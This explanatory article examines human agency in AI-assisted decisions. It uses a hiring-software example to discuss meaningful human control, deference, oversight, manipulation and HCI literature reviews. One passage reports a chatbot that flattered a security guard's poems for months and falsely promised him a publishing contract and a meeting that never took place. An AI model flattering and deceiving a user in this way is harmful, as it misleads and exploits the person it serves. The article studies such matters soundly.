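# Human agency in socio-technical AI systems

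## What human agency means when software takes part in a decision

Human agency is a person's capacity to decide and act for their own reasons and to affect what happens. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and designers of computer systems study it, and the subject has become more pressing as software has become part of decisions that people used to make unaided, such as whom to hire or which patient to see first. A person still takes part in most of these decisions, but it is hard to say how much of the outcome is that person's doing.

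The part of the definition about reasons comes from the philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces the standard account to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, people exercise agency when they act intentionally, which typically means acting for a reason. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar does both things, but only turning on the light is intentional. Social researchers put more weight on effects. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) define agency as people's ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. A prisoner can have good reasons for leaving and no way to act on them, so a full account needs to cover both reasons and effects.

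Autonomy is self-government, or acting on values and goals that one would endorse on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are their own, from freedom, which concerns whether they can act on them. Philosophers dispute the test of endorsement because a manipulated person may, on reflection, endorse what the manipulation produced. This objection matters when software can shape people's tastes as well as serve them.

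Software seldom produces an outcome by itself. In a socio-technical system, people, software, rules and organisations produce an outcome together, so no part alone explains it. Hiring for a single vacancy shows where control can lie.

### One vacancy, 200 applications

A recruiter receives 200 applications for a job. Software ranks them and shows her the top ten. She reads those carefully and picks one.

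The numbers in this example are invented, but the arrangement is common. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Software extracts facts from résumés and the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, scores each applicant by how closely the lists match, and passes a shortlist to staff, who make the final decision. People can exercise control at five points in this sequence.

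Someone has to decide what information the process gathers. Punzi and colleagues note that extracting facts from résumés remains hard because their layout and wording vary so much. If the software misreads an applicant's career, the applicant is at a disadvantage before the ranking starts, and the recruiter sees no sign of the error. The criteria for comparing applicants matter as much as the facts about them. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States and found that they used AI to draft job qualifications, interview questions and scoring rubrics.

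The software also determines which options the recruiter sees. Filters usually run before any ranking. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, lists work authorisation, location, salary band and minimum credentials among them. It argues that such constraints should not be hidden in an opaque score, and that their source and the policy for overriding them should be explicit. In the example, 190 of the 200 applicants are removed at this stage, and the recruiter cannot recover them by reviewing the remaining ten carefully. If the ranking were unrelated to her judgement, the applicant she would have liked best of all 200 would have a one-in-twenty chance of reaching her list. If the ranking tracked her judgement closely, that applicant would nearly always be on it, but she cannot tell from the ten which is the case.

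The recruiter has the final say and nobody overrules her, but she chooses from only 5% of the applicants. By filling the post she turns away 199 people, much as a person who turns on a light can alert a burglar without meaning to. She has reasons concerning only nine of the 199.

Someone or something must also carry out the choice. If the software sends 190 rejections as soon as it finishes ranking, the recruiter can no longer change her mind about the list. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 industry figure that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

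Finally, an applicant who thinks the ranking is wrong needs to be able to appeal to someone who will look again and has the power to change the result. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, and Punzi and colleagues point to its Article 86, which provides a right to a meaningful explanation from the organisation using such a system. An explanation may help with an appeal, but it does not reopen the decision, and it is of little use to applicants who never learn that software ranked them.

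The points before appeal closely resemble an older model from automation research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that machines can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. They focused on the human operator, but a hiring decision also affects applicants, who do not operate the system, so appeal needs to be a separate point.

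Other people, as well as the machine, have the control that the recruiter lacks. Somebody decided that she should see ten names rather than thirty, somebody wrote the filters, and a supplier chose the scoring model. Punzi and colleagues follow this chain from the company that makes a general-purpose AI model, through the company that builds a recruitment product on it, to the employer, and find that information can be lost at each handover. People can have made every design decision in the system without any of them being able to say why the eleventh applicant missed the list.

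### Feeling in control and having it

Felt control is a person's experience of causing or deciding something; psychologists call its moment-to-moment form the sense of agency. Actual control is the difference a person's decision makes to the outcome, whatever the person feels. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives a medical example in which a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change it, and the revised result must take effect. Philosophers have proposed stricter tests.

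How much control people feel they have over a decision can differ from how much they actually have. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed overwhelmingly said that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. Yet one senior specialist said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates whom an AI agent had approved. "I still feel I'm in control," she said, explaining that she remained responsible and the software did only what she told it to do. She may well be responsible, but that doesn't establish how much she influences who gets through. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check whom her filter had removed. Interviews like these can show where AI enters the work, but not how many hiring decisions would have been different without it.

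The senior specialist had delegated the screening. Delegation means deliberately handing a task or decision to another person or system. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Deference means adopting a system's preferred option in a decision that is formally one's own. Unlike delegation, it can happen without the person realizing it.

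Wilson and colleagues produced deference in an experiment that asked 528 people to pick three of five candidates for interview, using résumés with work histories of closely similar quality. Without AI recommendations, or with even-handed ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in some conditions up to 90% of the time. They had four minutes for each decision and no real post to fill, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a personnel department, though its direction is hard to dismiss.

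Overreliance is a narrower fault, in which a person accepts a system's output when it is wrong. Researchers can measure it only where a right answer exists. The candidates in the experiment were so evenly matched that it would be hard to call any single pick a mistake, though the pattern across picks was plainly biased. Overreliance is even harder to measure in ordinary hiring, since nobody learns how the 190 would have done the job.

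Deference does not always lead to worse choices. In two hiring experiments, *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed the final interview at a rate about 20 percentage points higher than finalists chosen from résumés. A recruiter who defers could therefore end up with stronger finalists, but she would still have given up some control, whether or not the result was worthwhile.

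Human oversight means that a person monitors a system and can correct, stop or overrule it. The AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

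The recruiter in the example could reject all ten names, but whether she oversees the exclusion of the other 190 depends on whether she can view them. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes a system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, that shows recruiters recommended candidates first but lets them skip the recommendations and search for themselves.

### Whose agency is at stake

The recruiter uses the system, and most research on AI and agency concerns users like her. The decision is about the applicant, who may never touch the software. His agency consists in being able to make his case, find out what counted against him and contest the result.

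The third person is the citizen, who lives with the effects of many such decisions even if none of them is about her. If most employers in a region buy the same ranking product, its criteria for a good applicant apply across much of the local labour market, though neither the recruiters nor the applicants chose them. Recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described early signs of something similar. They believed that applicants were using AI to mirror job advertisements, they relied on automated filters to handle the volume of applications, and some treated a résumé that fitted too well as a warning sign. A citizen can do little about this alone, but *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) defines human agency as a capacity of individual or collective actors. At this level, people exercise it through elections, unions, regulation and public argument.

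Giving one of these people more agency may reduce another's. A recruiter who can freely overrule the ranking has more control, but the applicant gains nothing if the recruiter does so on a hunch. Several recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described falling back on gut instinct and "vibe checks". The same person can also gain agency in one position and lose it in another. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who commonly reported that AI had made them more capable in their own lives but rarely that it had given them more power over institutions or society. One participant in Germany, an actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

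### Recommenders, risk scores, chatbots and AI agents

Some kinds of software take over more of the five points than others. A recommender selects and orders items for a user, as the ranking software does with applicants. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is, such as a borrower defaulting. A chatbot answers in conversation. An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little instruction.

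| | Information | Options | Choice | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | Draws on data about people and items | Selects and orders them | Left to the user | Left to the user |
| Risk score | Condenses a record into a number | Untouched, unless a cut-off removes people | Left to the user, unless a rule ties a result to the number | Left to the organisation |
| Chatbot | Selects and summarises what the user reads | Proposes them on request | Left to the user, who may ask for a verdict | Left to the user |
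| AI agent | Searches for what the task requires | Generates and discards them along the way | Makes many intermediate choices | Acts through its tools |

The table has no column for appeal because appeal depends on the organisation and the law, not the software. A system can also move between rows depending on how it is used. A score of 62 informs a recruiter's choice, but if a rule rejects everyone below 65, the choice is no longer hers. One recruiter in Surati and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT for the percentage match between a résumé and a job description, which made the chatbot a scoring system. Approving a chatbot's text also gives a person less control than it appears to. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI generated does not by itself establish control over the action it implements.

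The term "AI agent" can cause confusion with human agency. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it for software systems that are built around one or more AI models and act in an environment. The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. This definition does not involve reflecting on one's values. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy in this sense, though it has very little scope for action. A program that has many tools but stops to consult its user has low autonomy and wide scope for action.

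Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A recruiter acting as an operator plans the search herself and asks the agent for help when she wants it. As an observer, she finds out afterwards whom the agent invited.

An AI agent can take over more of the process than the other systems, but a system can affect a decision without being an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) points out that systems that only predict or classify do not usually count as agents, because they take no other action. The ranking software in the example only sorts, but its sorting kept the recruiter from seeing 190 people.

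### What each research method can measure

Researchers have used "agency" to mean several of these things. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviews 161 papers on human-computer interaction published between 1990 and 2022. In those papers, "agency" and "autonomy" could mean the experience of causing an outcome, material influence over a situation, or the experience that outcomes fit one's values, and few of the papers gave a specific definition. The reviewers sort these uses along four distinctions.

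Much of the variation in what "human agency" means comes from research method. A laboratory test of the sense of agency could record how strongly a recruiter feels that her click caused the hire. An experiment can measure deference by changing the software's recommendation and counting how often people follow it, but the participants know they are in a study. Field studies follow decisions with real consequences, though they often cannot show what would have happened without the software. A court ruling settles whether human review met a legal standard in one dispute. Records of chatbot use show what people asked and what the chatbot answered, but contain nothing about applicants who never came up. Interviews and surveys collect people's beliefs about their own control, which may be wrong. Philosophical analysis works out what would count as control, and literature reviews use the definitions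 in the studies they cover.

Three sound studies of the recruiter's work in the same week could reach different conclusions without contradicting one another. One could report high agency because she feels fully in charge, another low agency because she follows the ranking nine times out of ten, and a third adequate oversight because her work satisfies the law. Grouping the evidence by method makes it easier to tell a real disagreement from a difference in what the researchers measured.

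## Philosophical accounts of what it takes to keep control

The recruiter who picks one of ten names has the final say, but philosophers disagree about what else she needs to control the hire. Each account gives a test for control, and a hiring process can pass one and fail another.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own after launch. By the mid-2010s many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep meaningful control over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one and also applied it to self-driving cars.

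They argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having control. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on helps to cause what happens next, but has too little information and too few options to change it. A person may also control one part of a process but not a more important part. The recruiter is in that position, because the ranking removed 190 applicants before she began.

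The account builds on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Under this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it would have responded to strong reasons for doing otherwise and was their own. For example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has adopted the toss as their method and cannot shift responsibility to the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to people and machines acting together, and call the resulting conditions tracking and tracing.

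Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record does not prove this, because tracking depends on what the system would do if the reasons or the facts were different. One example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. It relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

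Suppose the recruiter wants someone who can calm angry customers, and the ranking model has learned to rank applicants higher if they list a particular software package, because past hires listed it. As long as applicants who list the package also tend to have the skill, the top ten will contain good candidates. But an applicant who has the skill but doesn't list the package will rank low, and if the recruiter decides the job needs something else, the order will stay the same. The system therefore fails the test even if everyone it shortlisted did well.

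A system can pass the test by tracking the reasons of people other than its user, such as its designers or legislators. A self-driving car, for example, should follow traffic laws rather than its driver's own interpretation of them. Hiring software could likewise track the employer's policy and ignore the recruiter's hunches. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, which is part of why the commander is culpable. By the same logic, an employer that sets a filter to exclude older applicants controls the exclusion. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the test may still disagree about which reasons are relevant, so the test cannot settle a dispute between an employer and an applicant over what the job should require.

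Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it does and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case is malicious, but the tracing condition is not met because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

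Hiring could go wrong in the same way. The supplier's engineers may know that the model handles career breaks badly but regard hiring as the employer's responsibility. The recruiter may accept that responsibility but believe the ranking is sound. The senior specialist who told Surati and colleagues that she remained responsible for what her AI agent did met half of the test. To meet the other half, she also had to know when the agent was likely to be wrong.

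Responsibility can also trace back to earlier conduct. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but he is responsible for having chosen to drink. A pilot who cannot inspect the collision-avoidance system during an emergency should have checked it, or had someone check it, before take-off. If the pilot did so but an engineer was careless, responsibility passes to the engineer. Designers have a duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. A recruiter working from a model's list of candidates cannot audit the model, but her employer could have tested it before buying it, and a supplier that prevented the test would bear more of the responsibility.

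People can therefore control a decision without approving it at the time. An employer that understood where the ranking failed and used it only for suitable vacancies might have more control over 190 automatic rejections than a recruiter who clicked "reject" 190 times. But this condition is demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders can currently meet it, since a general would have to assess everything from a weapon's accuracy around civilians to whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

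*Human-controllable AI* divides human agency differently, into the power to define a system's goals and final authority over its crucial decisions. In the example, the goal was set by whoever decided that the model should look for people who resemble past hires, and the recruiter has final authority over ten applicants. She can veto names on the list, but someone else designed it for a purpose she may not share. The paper also grades authority by risk. AI may decide alone on routine matters such as data entry and may propose decisions under supervision when the risk is moderate, but it should only support a human decision-maker when the risk is high. If hiring is high-risk, as it is under European law, automatically rejecting 190 people breaks this rule even though a person chooses whom to hire.

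A more recent proposal, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), shifts the focus away from software and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. Control in this sense requires, among other things, a loop in which someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. The recruiter's loop fails at the first step, because she hears nothing about the 190 and so cannot correct a ranking that discards good people.

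This definition can conflict with tracing. If a recruiter consistently gets excellent hires from software that nobody in the process understands, she seems to have control in Chin and colleagues' sense because she is achieving her goal, but the process fails the tracing test. An employer may care more about getting good hires, while a rejected applicant may care more that someone can answer for how the decision was made. This fits Chin and colleagues' view that control is always relative to a particular person or group.

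### Whose values guide the choice

The usual test of autonomy is endorsement on reflection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* distinguish three versions of it. In Harry Frankfurt's early work, endorsement requires a higher-order desire, a desire about one's desires. For Gary Watson, it requires a judgement that the action makes sense in terms of one's values, and for Michael Bratman, it depends on whether people's motives conform to their policies.

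Suppose the recruiter prefers candidates from large companies. She may want to have this preference, think it wise and follow it as a policy, and so pass all three versions. But she may have acquired it from two years of using software that put such candidates at the top of every list. In that case, the values guiding her choices came from the software's ranking, even though nobody interfered with the choices themselves.

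One response is to require less than endorsement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Gerald Dworkin came to hold that autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. The recruiter might have this capacity but never use it, because someone who has seen only one kind of list has little occasion to ask. In a philosophy thesis at University College London, Whittingham objects more generally to accounts that give a privileged part of the self control over the rest.

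Outside influence does not by itself make a person less autonomous. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that teachers, families, markets and stories always shape what people aspire to. A recruiter who learned her preferences from a mentor is no less autonomous as a result. An account of control therefore needs to explain how manipulation differs from the influence that everyone is under.

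Ji describes manipulation as influence that covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. But secrecy does not seem essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists tactics a man might use to get a woman to do what he wants, including nagging her continually, openly threatening to withdraw his friendship, and making her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the most influential account as one of trickery, in which manipulators try to make people violate what the manipulators themselves regard as norms of belief, desire or emotion. The paper rejects this account, although the account sorts many ordinary cases well.

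The ranking software could have three features that influence a recruiter in different ways. The first shows that an applicant has managed twelve people, which gives her a reason. The second sorts the list by score, which influences her without giving her a reason, much as alphabetical order would. The third warns her, whenever she departs from the ranking, that recruiters who do so make worse hires. If the supplier has no evidence for the warning and added it to undermine her confidence, the supplier has manipulated her. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment who followed a biased recommendation were influenced by it, but their deference alone does not show that they were manipulated.

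The trickery account struggles to explain cases where nobody intended the trick. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems for months, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The chatbot probably had no view about which norms he was violating. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids the problem by separating manipulated behaviour from manipulative behaviour. It defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that an injustice explains, so technology can manipulate people without any intent. But recognising manipulation then requires knowing what is unjust, and people disagree about injustice at least as much as about manipulation.

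### The applicant's side of the decision

All these tests apply to the recruiter or to the people behind her software. Ji objects that human oversight centres on the wrong person. Sound judgement by a judge, physician, caseworker or recruiter is only part of what matters to Ji, whose central question is whether the person subject to that judgement has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

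An employer could train the recruiter, show her all 200 applications and give her a week to read them. She would then have much more control, and the applicants might get a fairer reading, but they still could not do anything about the result. The tracing test does not give them that power either. It requires someone to recognise that others may have legitimate moral reactions to what the system does, so it includes applicants only as people who may blame someone.

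Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. A person opts when she faces a life-changing and largely irreversible decision and makes it as her own. She drifts when she enters a new life through inertia or procedure. The "illusion of opting" is drift, or a coerced change of outlook, that looks like a meaningful choice. One of Ji's examples is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the training seem valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs the degree leads to. A job site could have a similar effect if it kept rating an applicant an excellent match for warehouse supervision. He would apply freely each time, and after some years he might have a career he had never considered as a whole.

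The standard remedy for rejected applicants is recourse, which tells people what they would need to change to get a different result. An applicant might learn that a certificate would have put him in the top ten. Ji argues that recourse starts too late because it treats the criterion as fixed. The applicant learns how to meet it but gets no chance to argue that a certificate has little to do with the job.

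Ji argues that AI systems and the institutions that use them should make clear what prediction cannot settle about a person's future and fit guidance to people's circumstances, including how badly a mistake would hurt them. They should also repair the harm when a recommended path turns out badly. For the applicant, repair could mean a record of the assumptions that kept him off the list and a new hearing if they proved false.

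The objection succeeds against the view that a better-informed recruiter is all the protection an applicant needs. It is less clear how far the positive proposal extends. Choosing a career may transform a life, but most individual job applications don't. Also, 200 applicants for one post cannot each reshape its criteria without undoing one another's changes. Each applicant could have room to question a decision, but reshaping the criteria probably has to be done collectively, for instance through a union or regulator that can contest them before the ranking runs.

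### Agency spread across people and things

Some scholars reject the idea, common to the accounts so far, that control starts with people and may then pass to machines. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist of technology, argues that the capacity to act always depends on arrangements of people and things. Her *Agencies in Technology Design* cites a study of anaesthesia in which the work of keeping a patient alive passes gradually from the patient's body to an arrangement of staff, machines and routines, and then back. During the operation, no single part of that arrangement can keep the patient alive on its own.

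Bruno Latour made a more radical version of the argument in the essay *On Technical Mediation* (1994) and in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999). He argues that a person holding a gun is a different actor from the same person without one, so he rejects both the claim by opponents of unrestricted gun sales that guns kill people and the gun lobby's reply that people do. Someone who wanted only to injure may, with a gun in hand, want to kill. Latour concludes that action belongs to the whole association of people and things: "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." Similarly, a recruiter might open the ranking software to save time and end up wanting a 90% match, a goal she could not have had before the software produced percentages.

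Posthumanist design research doubts that there is a fixed boundary between people and their technology. *Co-Constructing Agency in Human-AI Interactions* (Luo, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) calls human agency "posthuman and sociotechnical from the outset". If so, there is no purely human control to preserve. Before the recruiter used the software, she relied on application forms, job advertisements and her colleagues' referrals, all of which affected whom she considered. This view is useful because it means that hiring with AI should be compared with hiring by those older methods, which had faults of their own.

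But knowing that many things caused an outcome does not settle who can answer for it or change it. A filter and a manager may both have contributed to a rejection, but only the manager can hear the applicant's case and reconsider. *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025) argues that people's agency depends on others who can interpret their reasons and respond to them, and that AI systems cannot take part in this exchange. Latour (2002) reports a related complaint from colleagues, who reproached him for confusing the moral reasons that people owe one another with the functional relations of technical objects. He had long tried to cast doubt on this distinction.

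Suchman accepts much of the reply. She quotes the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad's statement that "accountability is mandatory", and argues that people meet their responsibility by continuing to engage with technology's effects, rather than by controlling it or abdicating. In *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002), she considers control over design illusory and tells developers to give it up and take responsibility for their own place in the network. Luo and colleagues also ask who is responsible when people or AI gain or lose agency.

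The remaining disagreement is about what it takes to be answerable. Tracing requires a person who can understand the system and its effects. Suchman thinks developers see only part of the network they work in, and if she is right, large systems may have nobody who meets that requirement. The supplier would then have to answer for the model, the employer for the cut-off at ten and the recruiter for her choice. Dividing responsibility this way may be realistic, but an applicant could spend months being passed between the three, so somebody would still need the authority to put their answers together and reopen the case.

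### How tools can enlarge choice

Software can also give people control that they did not have before. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, an essay from an organisation that funds people building AI for human flourishing, compares AI with writing, maps and the abacus, which changed how people think and extended what they could do. Suppose a recruiter has two hours to read 200 applications, and each takes five minutes. She would read 24 and ignore the rest only because of their place in the pile. A search tool that finds every applicant who has changed careers would let her act on a preference that she could not have acted on unaided.

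The essay describes four ways technology can affect human judgement. Technology can augment judgement, as the search tool does, or configure the field in which people choose, as a sorted list does. It can also simulate judgement, for example by drafting a verdict on each candidate, or replace it by sending the rejections. Cosmos Institute considers augmenting and configuring more compatible with autonomy, though configuring can also infringe on it. Simulation leaves people choosing among ready-made answers, and replacement deprives them of the practice they need to deliberate well.

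Cosmos Institute adds that when a machine carries out decisions, people can regain the autonomy they lost by designing and overseeing the system, as when moderators write the rules for automated content checks. But the person who gains this autonomy may not be the one who lost it. If a recruiter stops judging applications and an engineer at the system's supplier starts writing the rules for judging them, the engineer gains the autonomy that the recruiter lost.

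Having more options is also different from governing oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that self-government does not guarantee a wider range of options. Someone can also gain options without becoming more self-governing. For example, a tool could give the recruiter access to all 200 applications while leading her to want whichever one it puts first.

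### What the tests leave to measurement

A single imagined case can refute a definition. Someone who presses a button when a light comes on can be in the loop without being in control, and no survey of actual button-pressers could overturn that. Imagined cases also show that a person can feel responsible for a system without understanding it. But they cannot show how often real recruiters are in that position.

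An investigator could test whether hiring software tracks the right reasons by changing relevant and irrelevant facts on a résumé, one at a time, and checking whether only the relevant changes affect the ranking. Testing for tracing would require asking the staff which applicants the system is likely to misjudge, checking their answers against its output, and finding out whether any of those who answered correctly expect to be held responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for social and psychological research on whether drivers can and will do their part when a semi-automated car needs them to. It is harder to establish whether a ranking instilled the recruiter's preferences, since that would take months of comparing her with recruiters who had seen different lists.

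Even all this evidence would leave some questions open. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to reasons reliably enough, and how reliable that is depends on the system's purpose and what is at stake. If a study found that the ranking misjudged one applicant in fifty, someone would still have to decide whether that was acceptable, and the employer and the applicants might well disagree.

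## Literature reviews of agency in human-computer interaction and the research they call for

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Its researchers have debated since the 1980s how much control users should have, and they have now published enough papers on agency and autonomy for others to review. These reviews can show what the researchers meant by agency, which parts of it they studied and which they neglected.

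### From keeping users in control to sharing the initiative

One of the field's best-known rules, "support internal locus of control", comes from *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a list by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that dates from 1985. In psychology, people have an internal locus of control when they believe that they themselves cause events. The current version of the rule, "Keep users in control", first explains that experienced users want to feel in charge. It also mentions users' annoyance when they cannot get the information they need or produce the result they want, which are losses of actual control. Another of Shneiderman's rules asks designers to make actions reversible where possible. Recruiting software that sends 190 rejections as soon as it finishes ranking applicants breaks that rule, even if the recruiter feels in charge.

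In *User Autonomy*, a text for a conference workshop, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. They described a colleague, "Jim", who welcomed video-conferencing equipment into his office but then discovered that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He attached an index card to flip down over the lens and sewed a felt bag to muffle the microphone. Jim could operate the equipment, but its designers had given him no way to decide when others could see and hear him. The workshop led to value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers consider values such as privacy and autonomy while they develop a technology.

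By the late 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build software that acts for users or better tools for users to act for themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for combining the two. Its example was LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked the user or drafted an appointment, which the user could edit before saving. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user's calendar for the relevant week instead of making a poor guess.

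The choice between acting and waiting depends on expected value. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, *b* the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and *c* the harm of acting when the user does not. Acting is better than waiting when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or when *p* is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). Suppose a wanted appointment saves the user four minutes and an unwanted one takes a minute to dismiss. The program should act whenever it is more than 20% sure that the user wants the appointment. If an unwanted appointment took 36 minutes to fix, the program would need to be more than 90% sure.

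This calculation can lead software to leave some decisions to people, but it includes only the benefits and harms to the user. If hiring software used it to decide when to send rejections, a mistaken rejection would count only for the harm to the recruiter, who might never find out about it. The software could therefore reject applicants on quite weak evidence, even though those rejected by mistake would lose a chance at the job.

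Heer (2019) argued in *Agency plus Automation* that the long focus on full automation had neglected systems that assist people's intellectual work without replacing it. The paper's examples are systems for preparing data, exploring data and translating text. In each, the software offers help unprompted, the person keeps control, and both work from a shared representation of the task. Slides from a year earlier, *Agency + Automation* (Heer, 2018), listed drawbacks of human control: people's biases, unclear intentions and tendency to give too much weight to the information in front of them. For example, a recruiter with time to read only 24 of 200 applications could easily give too much weight to those 24.

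*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) presents the views of 26 experts, who want AI systems to have high levels of both automation and human control. Whether a system achieves this depends on what "control" means, but researchers have often left such terms undefined.

### How Bennett and colleagues reviewed 161 papers

On 21 May 2022, Bennett and colleagues searched a database of computing research for papers with the terms "agency" and "autonomy" in their abstracts or keywords. They limited the search to leading journals and conferences in human-computer interaction and found 207 papers, 169 of them from CHI, the field's main conference. They then removed 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy, including one about the agency of parrots and one about automatic brakes in cars.

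To develop a classification system, the first author read 77 of the papers and labelled what each passage said about agency or autonomy. The reviewers grouped the resulting 466 labels into seven categories. The first author then classified all 161 papers, and a colleague independently classified 13 of them as a check. The two resolved their differences by discussion. The counts therefore depend largely on one person's reading of papers that were often vague, and are more reliable as rough proportions than as exact numbers.

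Only 58 papers explicitly defined agency or autonomy. Another 47 implied a meaning, and in 55 the meaning was less clear or inconsistent. One definition was circular, defining autonomy as a sense of "freedom and autonomy". A paper on cooperative games associated agency with making decisions rather than carrying them out, but later reported that players who gave the orders wanted more agency in actions such as shooting monsters. A few papers introduced agency or autonomy as a major theme and then never used the term again.

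The reasons for valuing agency were also often unclear. Bennett and colleagues found no clear reason in 57 papers. Ninety papers cited benefits for users, such as well-being or better learning, 23 cited benefits for other people or organisations, and 21 treated agency or autonomy as good in itself.

Some of the differences in meaning reflect the papers' topics. The largest group, 33 papers on ageing and accessibility, mostly dealt with what people were able to do. The 32 papers on games, social media and entertainment usually dealt with how free or in control people felt. Only 17 papers were about work. The search took place six months before ChatGPT was released, so it missed nearly all research on today's chatbots and AI agents.

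### Four distinctions

The table applies Bennett and colleagues' four distinctions to the recruiter and gives the number of papers on each side of each distinction. The numbers add up to more than 161 because a paper could fall into several categories.

| Distinction | What the paper considered | Papers | In the recruiter's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing outcomes or identity | Execution: carrying out a task | 122 | She contacts the candidates herself |
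| | Decision: making choices | 99 | She chooses whom to interview |
| | Self-congruence: outcomes that fit one's values and goals | 41 | The new employee is someone she would want, whoever made the choice |
| | Self-construction: effects on one's values, goals or identity | 24 | Years of using rankings change what she looks for |
| Material or experienced | Material: what a person can actually do | 113 | She can restore a rejected applicant |
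| | Experienced: what a person feels | 79 | She feels in charge of the hire |
| Time-scale | A few seconds or less | 13 | She clicks "invite" |
| | An episode of up to a few hours | 113 | She spends an afternoon screening |
| | Days or longer, up to a whole life | 77 | She keeps or loses her skill at judging applicants |
| Independence or interdependence | Independence: acting without relying on others | 50 | She can assess applicants without help |
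| | Interdependence: acting with others' support | 54 | A colleague helps her challenge the ranking |

Almost every paper considered how people cause outcomes, but only 54 considered identity. This matters when people hand work to software, because they may get an outcome that fits their values without deciding or doing anything. People may also value carrying out a task for its own sake. Some studies of people in supported living found that doing everyday activities for themselves supported their sense of self. Other studies linked letting intelligent technology carry out a task with a loss of flexibility. A recruiter who sets the criteria but never reads an application may be slow to notice that the criteria need changing.

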